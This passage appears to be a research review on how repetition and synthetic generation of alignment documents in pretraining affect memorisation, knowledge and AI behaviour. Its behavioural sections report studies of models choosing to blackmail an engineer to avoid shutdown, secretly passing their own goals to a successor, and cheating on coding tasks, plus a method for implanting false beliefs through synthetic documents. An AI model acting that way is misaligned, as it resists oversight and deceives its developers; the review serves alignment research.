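- **Duplication.** The proportion rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies.
- **Longer prompts.** The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

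A model can easily complete some passages it has never seen, such as lists of consecutive numbers. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different data. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a similarly sized model that had trained on them.

The effect of duplication was less regular in other models. A 3-billion-parameter T5 model, which learns to fill in missing tokens, memorised 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for an ordinary model of similar size. The T5 models also memorised passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, because many of the less repeated passages were mostly blank space. Researchers who rely on duplicates already in a dataset can therefore confuse the effect of repetition with that of predictable text.

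*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) also found an effect of model size. A 3-billion-parameter model reproduced more of its training text than a 1-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. The comparison used partial overlap because the smaller model recited passages exactly too rarely for exact matches to be useful.

Wei and colleagues avoided the problem with natural duplicates by randomly choosing which passages to add and whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They found that memorisation depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the training set. The same number of copies produced less memorisation in a 500-billion-token run than in a 100-billion-token run. Models could also forget passages that appeared only early in training. A developer who increases the training budget but keeps the number of passes fixed should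 therefore expect the model to retain less of the corpus's wording, especially if the corpus appears only near the start.

The models in *Hubble* memorised some of the added passages without any measured loss of general ability, so memorisation alone isn't proof of damage. Hernandez and colleagues did find damage, but it coincided with memorisation of a much larger share of the repeated text.

### Cases where repetition improves generalisation

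In some settings, models do better on new problems when they are trained on fewer distinct examples, each repeated more often. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on mathematical tasks with computer-generated examples. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. The researchers trained each model on about a billion examples in total, varied how many were distinct, and counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 the model could identify.

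| Distinct examples | Average passes | Divisors identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1,000 | 21 |
| 5 million | about 200 | 38 |
| 25 million | 42 | 62 |
| 50 million | about 21 | 60 |
| 100 million | about 10 | 37 |
| Unlimited | about 1 | 27 |

Models with too few distinct examples overfitted, but models with unlimited fresh examples also did badly. A second task was to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. None of the 30 models trained on 600 million fresh examples learned anything useful, while 22 of the 25 models trained for 12 passes over 50 million distinct examples reached at least 50% accuracy.

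Another of their experiments looks more like repeating a small corpus within a large mixture. A quarter of the training examples came from a fixed set of 50,000, each seen about 3,000 times, and the rest were fresh. These models identified 67 divisors on average, compared with 25 for models trained only on fresh examples. Choosing the repeated examples carefully made little difference, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers put repeated and fresh examples in separate batches. Charton and Kempe leave open why the repetition helped.

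These tasks differ from pretraining on alignment documents in ways that could matter a great deal. Each has a single correct procedure, and the repeated examples and the test problems come from the same task. Ordinary text contains names, phrasing and other details that no rule can predict, so a model can lower its training loss by memorising them without getting better at predicting new text. The models also had only 22 million to 35 million parameters and no other abilities to lose.

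In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in larger language models. They fine-tuned models on long reasoning traces, which are solutions that spell out each step before the answer. With the number of training updates fixed, Olmo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 38.4% on three tests of mathematics and science after 128 passes over 400 traces, and 17.2% after one pass over 51,200 traces.

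The scores stopped improving around when the model had memorised the traces. Its loss on held-out traces rose with more passes, which would normally be a sign of harmful overfitting. But too many passes did hurt a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 29.1% after 8 passes and only 12.4% after 128, with the number of updates still fixed.

Much of the benefit probably came from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit. After one pass over the large dataset, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers, compared with 89% after 32 passes over a smaller one. Training on traces that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the repetition may have drawn out abilities the model already had instead of teaching new ones.

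Alignment documents in pretraining mostly describe how an AI should behave, while the reasoning traces demonstrate the kind of answer that the tests require. The fine-tuning runs also repeated their whole dataset, so the traces didn't have to compete with fresh web text for the model's capacity. And the model had finished pretraining before it saw the traces, whereas the effect of alignment documents added during pretraining must survive all the training that follows. Still, the reasoning experiments give a developer one reason not to reject a high pass count because of held-out loss alone, since the model's test scores more than doubled while that loss was rising.

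## Comparisons of repeated text with newly generated text

In the worked example above, a developer with 41 million tokens of alignment text needed about six times as much to fill a 1% share in 20 passes. The quickest way to get more is to have a language model write it. Several teams have compared training on generated text with repeating the original, but they measured the models' knowledge or how well the models predicted ordinary text, not how they behaved.

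### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, tried to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. They chose obscure texts. GPT-4 answered only 51% of the questions about them from memory, compared with 86% when it had the texts in front of it. The team's method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. **Extract entities.** GPT-4 receives one document and lists the important people, things and concepts in it. For an article about American dentistry, the list includes "fluoride", "enamel" and "checkups".
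2. **Write about the links.** GPT-4 receives the document again with two or three entities from the list, and writes a passage about how they relate to each other in that document. The team did this for every pair of entities and for some groups of three.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of entities. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs, so GPT-4 can write hundreds of passages without covering the same topic twice. The method expanded the 1.3 million tokens 350-fold, to 455 million. The same expansion would turn the 14-million-token story corpus into 4.9 billion tokens, enough to fill 1% of a 500-billion-token run with almost no repeats.

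The team then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without giving it the texts to consult. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Extra training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Source texts, 4 passes | 38.2% |
| EntiGraph text, 2 passes | 56.2% |
| None, but with passages from the source retrieved for each question | 60.4% |

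Training on repeated copies of the source did slightly worse than no extra training, while training on EntiGraph's generated text gave about 80% of the improvement that came from looking up the answers. After further training to follow instructions, the EntiGraph model could also summarise the books from memory. When asked for longer summaries, the EntiGraph model added more of the important points and only a few more false claims, whereas the model trained on the source mostly added false claims. On 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, EntiGraph raised accuracy on exam questions from 48.3% to 53.9%.

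However, the comparison with repetition is uneven. The repetition run made four passes over the source, or about 5 million tokens, while the EntiGraph run used about 910 million. The team chose four passes by testing different settings on separate questions. Matching the EntiGraph run's token count by repetition would have taken 700 passes, which might have done better or much worse than four.

### Why rephrasing levels off sooner

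Yang and colleagues also tried rephrasing, in which GPT-4 rewrote each whole document many times in easier or harder language. Accuracy rose so slowly that they stopped at 38 million tokens. Rephrasing was clearly behind EntiGraph at that size, where the team's fitted curve puts EntiGraph's accuracy at about 51%. The gap therefore did not depend on EntiGraph's much larger final corpus.

Copied wording doesn't explain the gap either. Only 0.5% of the eight-token sequences in the rephrased text also appeared in the source, compared with 0.2% for EntiGraph. This test did not measure whether the rephrasings resembled one another, but the more likely problem is that a rephrased document makes the same points as the original, usually in the same combinations.

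The team illustrated this with a simple mathematical model. Suppose that a source states how A relates to B and how B relates to C, but never mentions A and C together. A learner that only memorises stated relations will not know how A relates to C, however often it sees the source. EntiGraph picks A and C, traces the connection through B and writes it down. After t such passages, the fraction of all possible relations that the learner knows is approximately

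$$p+C\left(1-\sum_k \mu_k(1-a_k)^t\right).$$

Here p is the fraction of relations stated in the source, and C is the fraction that can be deduced by chaining stated relations together. The relations fall into groups. Group k contains a fraction μ_k of all relations, and each new passage has probability a_k of stating any given relation in that group. Relations that lie on many chains come up early and rare ones come up late, so knowledge grows quickly at first, then slowly until it reaches a ceiling.

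In this model, rephrasing adds nothing because it restates relations the learner has already learned. In practice, rephrasing helps somewhat, since language models rarely learn a fact well from a single wording. EntiGraph's returns also diminish, but later. The fitted curve levels off at about 64.5%, and doubling the corpus to 910 million tokens would add only about 3 percentage points.

### Active Reading

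In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2026) ran a better-matched comparison. They generated about 4 billion words with each method and trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps, with 10% ordinary web text mixed in. Their method, Active Reading, first asks a language model to suggest ways of studying a particular document, such as making a timeline, writing a song or linking its contents to familiar people and events. The model then applies each suggestion separately to produce a new document.

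The team tested factual recall with 3,449 difficult questions based on Wikipedia articles and questions about companies' financial filings. The financial results below cover only questions that ask for a piece of information from a filing.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 4% |
| Original documents, repeated | 16% | 18% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 44% |
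| Generated questions and answers | 48% | 44% |
| Active Reading, general | 63% | 66% |
| Active Reading, tailored to the test | 66% | 61% |

Paraphrasing clearly beat repetition, but its benefit levelled off quickly as Lin and colleagues generated more text. They suggest that a model can paraphrase a document in only a limited number of ways. The benefit of generated questions and answers also levelled off, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. Active Reading's advantage probably doesn't come from practising the test format, because on Wikipedia the general version did nearly as well as the one tailored to the test, and on the financial filings it did better.

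However, many of the questions in the full financial set require calculation or inference, not just recall. On that set, the better Active Reading model scored 27%, while the original model scored 44% when given the filings. As with the fictional dispatching charter, good recall of a principle doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it.

The team also tested how well the model learned the target articles when they made up a smaller share of the training data. Adding generated text about other Wikipedia articles sharply reduced recall until the team raised the learning rate 30-fold and increased the share of ordinary pretraining text. Recall then recovered even as the share of text about the target articles fell from 80% to 2.5%, with the number of training steps on that text held constant. For a developer who can devote only a small share of training data to alignment text, this result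 is more encouraging than the 30% threshold in the invented-biography experiments, but the 8-billion-parameter model was much larger and had already finished pretraining.

Lin and colleagues applied Active Reading to 6 million Wikipedia articles, producing a trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these tokens answered factual questions better than the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

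### Gains in general prediction

Generated text can also help a model predict ordinary text, but the gain per token may be small. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text. Repetition alone gave a held-out loss of 3.55 after they tuned the number of passes and the weight decay. They then used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each document 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, and mixed the rewrites with the repeated originals. This lowered the loss to 3.41, and by that point the improvement had almost levelled off.

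The team estimated that repetition alone would have needed 1.48 times as much real text, or 96 million more tokens, to reach the same loss. The rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens, so each generated token was worth, on average, only about 3% of a new real one. Generation was still worthwhile because no more real text was available and further repetition would have helped very little.

The arrangement of the text also mattered. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text that ended with the original raised the gain from the equivalent of 1.48 times as much real text to 1.64 times. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80 times. With these long documents, the model could train for five times as many steps before overfitting, making 32 passes over the real text instead of 16.

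*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found a similar advantage with models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters, each given only a tenth of the text usually recommended for its size. Throughout training, text generated from this supply gave better results than repeating it, and the runs that used repeated text deteriorated quickly once they stopped improving.

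### Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining

In most of these experiments the generator had trained on far more text than the source, so some of the gain could have come from its outside knowledge. In September 2025, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, described a method in which the generator learns from the same text as the final model. The lead author had also led the EntiGraph work. The method has three steps:

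1. **Pair related documents.** The team converted each document into a vector, a list of numbers, so that documents with similar content had similar vectors. They then paired documents whose similarity exceeded a threshold, such as a research paper and computer code that implements it.
2. **Train a generator.** Starting with a model pretrained on the same collection, they trained it to predict the second document of a pair, d₂, from the first, d₁. Formally, they maximised the sum of log p(d₂ | d₁) over all the pairs. One document could have several partners, which encouraged the generator to produce varied text.
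3. **Generate new documents.** They gave the generator random documents from the collection, and it wrote a new related document for each.

The team compared the method with 20 passes over the same collection, at the same training budget. They also trained a reference model on far more unique text to see how much a developer could gain if the text weren't scarce. In the smallest experiment, the collection held 10 billion tokens, the budget was 200 billion, and the reference model was trained on 200 billion unique tokens. The method filled 37.5% of the budget with generated text and the rest with 12.5 passes over the original collection.

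The larger experiments used a collection of 50 billion tokens and a budget of a trillion. Their reference model was trained on 482 billion unique tokens, repeated about twice. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added the 6-billion-parameter model in a later version of the paper.

| Parameters and budget | Accuracy with repetition | Gain from generated text | Gain from more unique text | Accuracy gain recovered | Perplexity gain recovered |
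|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | 2.3 points | 5.5 points | 42% | 52% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points | 49% | 17% |
| 6 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3% | 1.3 points | 2.3 points | 58% | 29% |

The accuracy columns show averages over six question-answering tests, and the last column shows perplexity on held-out web pages. The paper's main claim, that generated text recovers up to about 60% of the gain from unique text, is based on accuracy. At the trillion-token scale the accuracy gains are small, and the 6-billion-parameter model trained on generated text beat the reference model on two of the six tests. Differences this small are probably very noisy. Perplexity is usually less noisy, and by that measure the recovered gain at the trillion-token scale was much smaller.

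Generated text outperformed 20 passes over the original text in all three settings, without help from a stronger model. A small alignment corpus probably has too few pairs of related documents to train such a generator on its own. A developer could instead train the generator on pairs of ordinary web documents and then apply it to the alignment documents, although the new documents might depart from the intended principles.

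### The best split between repeating and rewriting

A developer can both repeat existing text and generate new text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* looks for the best combination, counting the computation needed to generate the new text.

In the data-limited experiments, the researchers started with 5 billion tokens of educational web pages and trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they pretrained a generator of the same size with a single pass over the same pages, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from a stronger model so that it could rewrite pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations.

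The researchers measured each budget by the number of passes over the original pages it would allow if they generated nothing. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites they tested rose from 13% at a budget of 3 passes to 71% at a budget of 24. With the part of the budget used for generation subtracted, these shares correspond to 2.4 and 4.8 passes over the original pages. So when the budget grew eightfold, the best number of passes only doubled, and rewrites took up most of the rest. Repetition alone gave a worse final result at every budget above 3 passes.

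The paper's formula for the loss explains why the best mixture contains both kinds of text. With g as the share of rewrites and r = (1 − g)D/U as the number of passes over the original text, it is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E(g)+P(1-g)^s\max(r-1,\,0).$$

The last term penalizes repetition and shrinks as rewrites replace repeated pages. E(g) reflects how closely the mixture resembles the test text, so it rises if rewrites displace too much natural text. Generating rewrites also takes extra computation, which leaves fewer training tokens, D, when total computation is fixed.

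The exact split didn't matter much. At the largest budget, the formula recommended 47% rewrites for the 3-billion-parameter model, or 9.6 passes over the original pages, and the loss was only 1.1% higher than with 71% rewrites. The type of test mattered more. Rewrites improved results on mathematics and code at every budget, but on general question answering, repetition alone was better at budgets of up to 6 passes.

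Kim and colleagues also found that generated text should make up most of the mixture when real text is very scarce. The best share of generated text was 75% for ordinary rewrites and 90% for the long documents. But they used 16 to 32 passes over the real text, far more than 4.8. They also tuned weight decay to allow heavy repetition and did not limit computation, and these two choices probably account for much of the difference.

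Both teams tested how well models predicted general text, and neither included fresh text in the mixture, so the best split for an alignment corpus could be quite different. But these results suggest keeping the original documents in the mixture for at least a few passes.

### When new text is still repetition

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested whether models treat semantic duplicates, which say the same thing in different words, like exact copies. They looked at gradients, which give the direction and amount by which training on a document would change each parameter. If g and g′ are the gradients for two documents, their similarity is

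$$\text{sim}=\frac{g\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means the two documents push the model in exactly the same direction, and a value near 0 means their effects are unrelated.

The researchers altered copies of 1,000 web documents by translating them into Chinese, French and German, replacing some characters, dropping some words or capitalising every other letter. In weaker models, the gradients of a document and its altered copy were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, they were consistently more similar. Larger models also reached this point after fewer training steps.

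The likely reason is that a weak model learns mostly from surface features such as spelling and language, while a capable model represents the meaning the two versions share. If so, a paraphrase should also become more like an exact copy as models improve, but the team tested translations and small edits, not paraphrases.

Kazdan and colleagues derived a formula for the effect of this overlap. Suppose that n documents express K different meanings equally often, and that ρ is the typical similarity between the effects of two documents with the same meaning. The number of independent documents that would give an equally varied training signal is

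$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)/K}.$$

The effective number of documents is n if ρ is 0 and cannot exceed K if ρ is 1. For values of ρ in between, it levels off at K/ρ as n grows.

Tice and colleagues built a corpus of about 7.5 million documents on 2,671 scenarios. If each scenario counted as one meaning, the effective number of documents would be about 258,000 with ρ at 0.01, 27,000 with ρ at 0.1, and 5,300 with ρ at 0.5. These values of ρ are illustrative because nobody has measured it for this corpus. Documents about the same scenario can differ in meaning, so the true figures would be higher.

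Comparing vectors is a way to look for semantic duplicates with less computation. Kazdan and colleagues converted about 190 million web documents into vectors and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. As the collection grew, the similarity at first rose at a predictable rate. Beyond about 10 million documents, near-duplicates became much more common than that trend predicted. In a fully synthetic collection of 44 million documents, the same change appeared at about a tenth of that size, so the synthetic text was less varied than its size suggested.

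It is less certain that semantic duplicates harm a model. The researchers couldn't train models large enough to recognise them, so they used exact copies instead. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from limited pools, and the damage grew with model size. But in Lin and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model learned more facts from paraphrases than from exact repeats, so even a fairly capable model can benefit from new wording.

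Some overlap in meaning is also intended in an alignment corpus, because the developer wants every document to teach the same principles. But if the documents also share a setting, a plot or a line of reasoning, the model may learn to follow a principle only in those circumstances. A trial with a small model may not reveal this problem, since a small model can learn something new from documents that a larger one would treat as near-copies.

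### The costs of generation

#### Computation

Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token. *Rewriting Scaling Laws* estimates that generating each token with a model of N_g parameters takes another 4N_g, half for processing the source document and half for writing the new one. If the two models are the same size, generating a token and training on it takes about two-thirds more compute than training on an existing token.

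Generating new text for an alignment corpus takes little computation. Generating 5 billion tokens for a 500-billion-token run would add about 0.7% to the run's computation if the generator were the same size as the model, or about 7% if it were ten times larger. A developer could also reuse the text for later models.

The estimate assumes that the generated document is as long as its source. Costs rise if the generator must process a long document again for every short passage it produces. The EntiGraph researchers paid more than $5,000 in 2024 for 28 million tokens of questions and answers, because GPT-4 had to process so much text for each short question.

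#### Factual drift

Generated text can also depart from its source. Yang and colleagues checked 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph corpus by hand. About 53% were opinions or interpretations. The source supported 94% of the factual sentences, though the sample was small and the true proportion could be anywhere from 89% to 99%.

The paper attributes this accuracy partly to the simplicity of the books and warns that a generator could make more mistakes with difficult material. A constitution with carefully qualified rules might be difficult in this way. Random mistakes may partly cancel out across many documents, but if the generator consistently misreads an exception to a rule, generating more text will reinforce the error.

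The interpretive sentences may matter more for alignment than the factual ones. A constitution often leaves room for judgement about how a principle applies to a new case, so generated text that explains the application has to rely on the generator's judgement. The developer would then be training the new model partly on the generator's values.

#### The generator's knowledge and habits

Some of the gains in these experiments probably came from the generator's own training data. *Rewriting Scaling Laws* also tested rewrites when natural text was plentiful. The rewrites came from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on specialised collections of mathematics and code. In the largest runs, replacing all the natural text with rewrites cut the prediction error on mathematics by 40% and on code by 49%. For general web text, the best share of rewrites was only 32%. The most likely explanation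 is that the rewrites contained mathematics and code from SmolLM2's training that the original web pages lacked.

Outside knowledge can't explain all of the gain from generated text. When the EntiGraph researchers replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B, a generator similar to the model they were training, accuracy was lower but rose at the same rate as they added text, and EntiGraph still beat rephrasing. This suggests that the generator's ability affected the overall level of accuracy, while the variety of the text produced the steady improvement. Kim and colleagues found that, with the same generator, a model five times larger gained more from generated text than the smaller one did. If the text had mainly helped a weak model catch up with a stronger generator, the larger model should have gained less.

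A developer can check whether the generator affects the trained model's behaviour by training one model on text from a strong generator and another on text from a generator no more capable than the model being trained. For an alignment corpus, comparing generators from different developers would also help. If the source document and instructions are the same but the trained models behave differently, some of that behaviour must have come from the generators.

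## Behavioural experiments with alignment documents

Several teams have trained models on alignment documents and tested how the models behave. Their experiments vary the content of the documents, the size of the corpus and the stage of training that uses it, but hardly ever the number of passes. In the largest experiment, training made about one pass through the corpus.

### Thousands of documents about the same decisions

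Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenarios in which an AI must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned but tempting one, which might, for example, help the AI gain resources or avoid shutdown. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own.

Other language models wrote documents for 2,671 of these scenarios about an AI that faces a similar choice, takes the aligned action and has reasons for rejecting the alternative. They also wrote a matching set in which the AI takes the misaligned action. The team compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. For the models in the last two rows of the table, synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text in both pretraining and midtraining.

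| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with documents | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most material about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

The held-out scenarios came from an AI safety textbook, and no documents were generated for them, so the fall from 40% to 6% can't come from memorised answers to those questions. But the held-out questions had the same two-option format and covered many of the same risks, so they test only limited generalisation beyond the training documents.

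Other tests suggest that the effect was fairly narrow. The aligned documents barely changed the models' scores for general personality traits such as extraversion. They also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. All four models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

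#### One pass, but many repeated ideas

The two document sets total about 14.9 million documents and 11 billion tokens, so the aligned set has roughly 5.5 billion tokens. The aligned model trained on about 5 billion tokens from this set in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, which is about one pass in total. Tice and colleagues describe no deliberate repetition of the documents.

The ideas recur much more often, because each scenario has about 2,800 aligned documents. If the generators used the paper's six document types equally often, each scenario would have about 470 documents of each type, all based on the same situation, choice and list of topics. Many of these are probably semantic duplicates. The experiment shows that a model can learn from thousands of versions of the same decision, but it doesn't show how many versions the model needed.

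The change in behaviour may have needed far fewer tokens of alignment documents than the full run contained, because most models reached their final rate of misaligned choices fairly early in midtraining. The measurements were 8.4 billion tokens apart, and with alignment documents at 1% of the data, each interval contains only about 84 million tokens of them.

Generating about a billion tokens of documents with small commercial models cost $500. At that price, the whole aligned set would cost about $2,750, compared with about $35,000 to train one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to repeat documents of this kind rather than generate new ones, although more careful writing and checking would cost more.

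The aligned documents may also have reduced general ability slightly. After post-training, the model trained with aligned documents averaged 45% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the model trained without them. The largest drops were on simple science questions and everyday physical reasoning. The team trained only one model in each condition, so some of the difference could be variation between runs.

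#### Why stories did worse

Tice and colleagues also tried filling 1% to 2% of midtraining with their two collections of stories about good AIs. Models trained on either collection did much worse on the same test than models trained on the scenario documents. The stories rarely involved the kind of high-stakes choices in the test, and many of their tokens went to plot, scenery and other characters.

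The number of texts also differed greatly. The rewritten novels total 880 million tokens but only 5,219 texts, and there are 28,872 shorter stories. Based on the average length of the scenario documents, 500 million tokens would hold about 680,000 scenarios, each built around a decision by an AI. A developer who looks only at the token count could badly overestimate how many examples of AI behaviour a corpus contains.

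### Adding the documents late

In further runs, the team added the aligned documents only near the end of training. One model trained on 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, and another trained on the same 500 million tokens after midtraining, in a final stage of a billion tokens. The table shows results for the scenarios that had documents. The last column gives the rate after post-training, without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer can give a model before a conversation).

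| Aligned documents added | Tokens of documents | Share of that stage | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9% | 13% |
| In midtraining only | 500 million | 1% | 6% | 24% |
| In the final billion tokens | 500 million | 50% | 1% | 15% |

Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect, although there were only one-eleventh as many. After post-training, the model that had seen documents throughout did best, but the final-stage model was only 2 percentage points behind. This supports moving a small corpus to a short, late stage as an alternative to repeating it.

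The last two rows also nearly isolate the effect of the share. Both models went through the same documents about once, but the share was 50 times higher in the final stage than in midtraining. The model trained on the documents in the final stage made fewer misaligned choices after post-training. The higher share may have helped, or the documents may have worked better because they came later. But in a parallel pair of models trained on filtered web text, the rates were nearly equal when the system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, at 12.6% for midtraining and 12.4% for the final stage.

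A model that saw the misaligned documents throughout training made misaligned choices 27% of the time after post-training, less often than the model that never saw them. A model that saw them only late in training did so about 45% of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove, but they have no firm explanation. Without one, developers can't assume that a model will copy the behaviour its documents describe.

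### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents in a model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on no extra documents. They then trained all three with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

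The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents:

- **The scenarios of Tice and colleagues.** The three models came in the expected order, with the aligned documents giving the best results. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often.
- **Conversations.** On most of the seven tests, aligned and misaligned documents led to similar behaviour. Aligned documents did better on a blackmail test, but misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being.
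- **Tasks that involve taking actions.** These included tests of whether a model would secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems. On average, the three models didn't differ significantly.

On the conversation tests, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as models trained without the extra documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked mainly by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of what the AI in the text did.

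The researchers also say that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. That may be part of the explanation, but it's unlikely to be all of it. The documents made up 100% of the data in their training stage, and Tice and colleagues got large effects from 500 million tokens. The studies also differed in model size, post-training and how realistic the tests were. The model in the later study did learn from the documents, since its choices changed in scenarios close to them. More passes might have strengthened that effect, but nothing in the results suggests that they would have broadened it.

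### Corpus size and recitation in Anthropic's experiments

Kutasov and colleagues found broader effects with less text. One of their main tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail. The model is in charge of a fictional company's email. It learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair.

The 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misaligned behaviour on a group of tests involving blackmail and similar situations, even though the stories weren't about such situations. A much larger corpus, which combined documents about the constitution with positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

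In a comparison of several models, those trained on larger corpora generally did better, and the team expects further gains from more text. However, the smaller corpora weren't random samples of the larger ones. Their slightly different mix of documents could account for some of the trend, although the team thinks this effect was small. A larger corpus also means more training. To tell whether the gain came from new documents or from more training, the team would have needed to repeat a small corpus until it matched a large one in total tokens.

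In another experiment, the team added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to its existing documents. The AIs in these stories set healthy boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and many of the stories showed ordinary exchanges with users. Misaligned behaviour, including blackmail, fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. New text with a different focus therefore helped even though the existing documents already covered the constitution.

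#### Did the models only learn to recite?

Models that recalled more of the constitution tended to blackmail less and to give better answers to open-ended questions about values.

The correlation is evidence that the models learned more than recitation, because recitation alone could have improved recall without changing the other two. It doesn't show that recall causes better behaviour, since a larger or better corpus could have improved all three separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap, so even a model that knows the constitution well may not fully apply it to itself.

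The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, whereas the effects in OpenAI's study faded. This reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's targeted mathematics, coding and reasoning. The documents also differed, since many of them explained the principles behind good behaviour. Either difference could explain the contrasting results.

#### Quality as well as quantity

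The number of tokens can be a poor guide to how well a dataset works, as a related experiment with chat transcripts shows. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which an AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas. This worked as well as 85 million tokens of conversations closely modelled on the tests. As the last step in producing the smaller set, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. A developer who is short of good text may therefore gain more by rewriting weak documents than by making more passes over the corpus.

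### Smaller corpora and later training

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues tested how documents about a specification affect what a model learns from later fine-tuning. In a toy example, they fine-tuned two models on identical conversations about favourite cheeses. Before this, they had trained one model on documents that explained the cheese preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

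For a more realistic test, the team trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about self-preservation and related principles, then fine-tuned them on short conversations. Misaligned behaviour in email scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

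The number of fine-tuning conversations ranged from 1,250 to 80,000, while the documents stayed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, one model needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same result. This comparison can't show whether a smaller corpus, or several passes over one, would have worked as well.

A very small corpus can also change behaviour, though perhaps not for long. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that associate a helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The comparison was uneven because the first model learned from about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million.

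The advantage disappeared after both models had trained on 5,000 unrelated examples. But in Tice and colleagues' experiments, much of the effect remained after post-training on more than 2 million conversations. The larger corpus may have made the effect more durable, but the studies also used different models, training methods and tests. Nobody has checked whether more passes over the animal documents would have made their effect last.

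### How much variety a corpus needs

The best evidence on variety comes from experiments with false facts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, October 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on documents written as if a false claim were true, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. It then tested whether the model only repeated the claim or also used it, for example when writing code for a smart oven.

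One experiment kept a corpus about a false fact at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest variety, every document paraphrased a single description of the fact. More variety made little difference when the researchers asked the model about the fact directly, but it helped a great deal when the model had to apply the fact in other contexts.

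Tens of thousands of paraphrases of an alignment principle might therefore teach a model to describe the principle correctly without teaching it to follow it in a new case. A test made up only of questions about the principle would not detect this failure.

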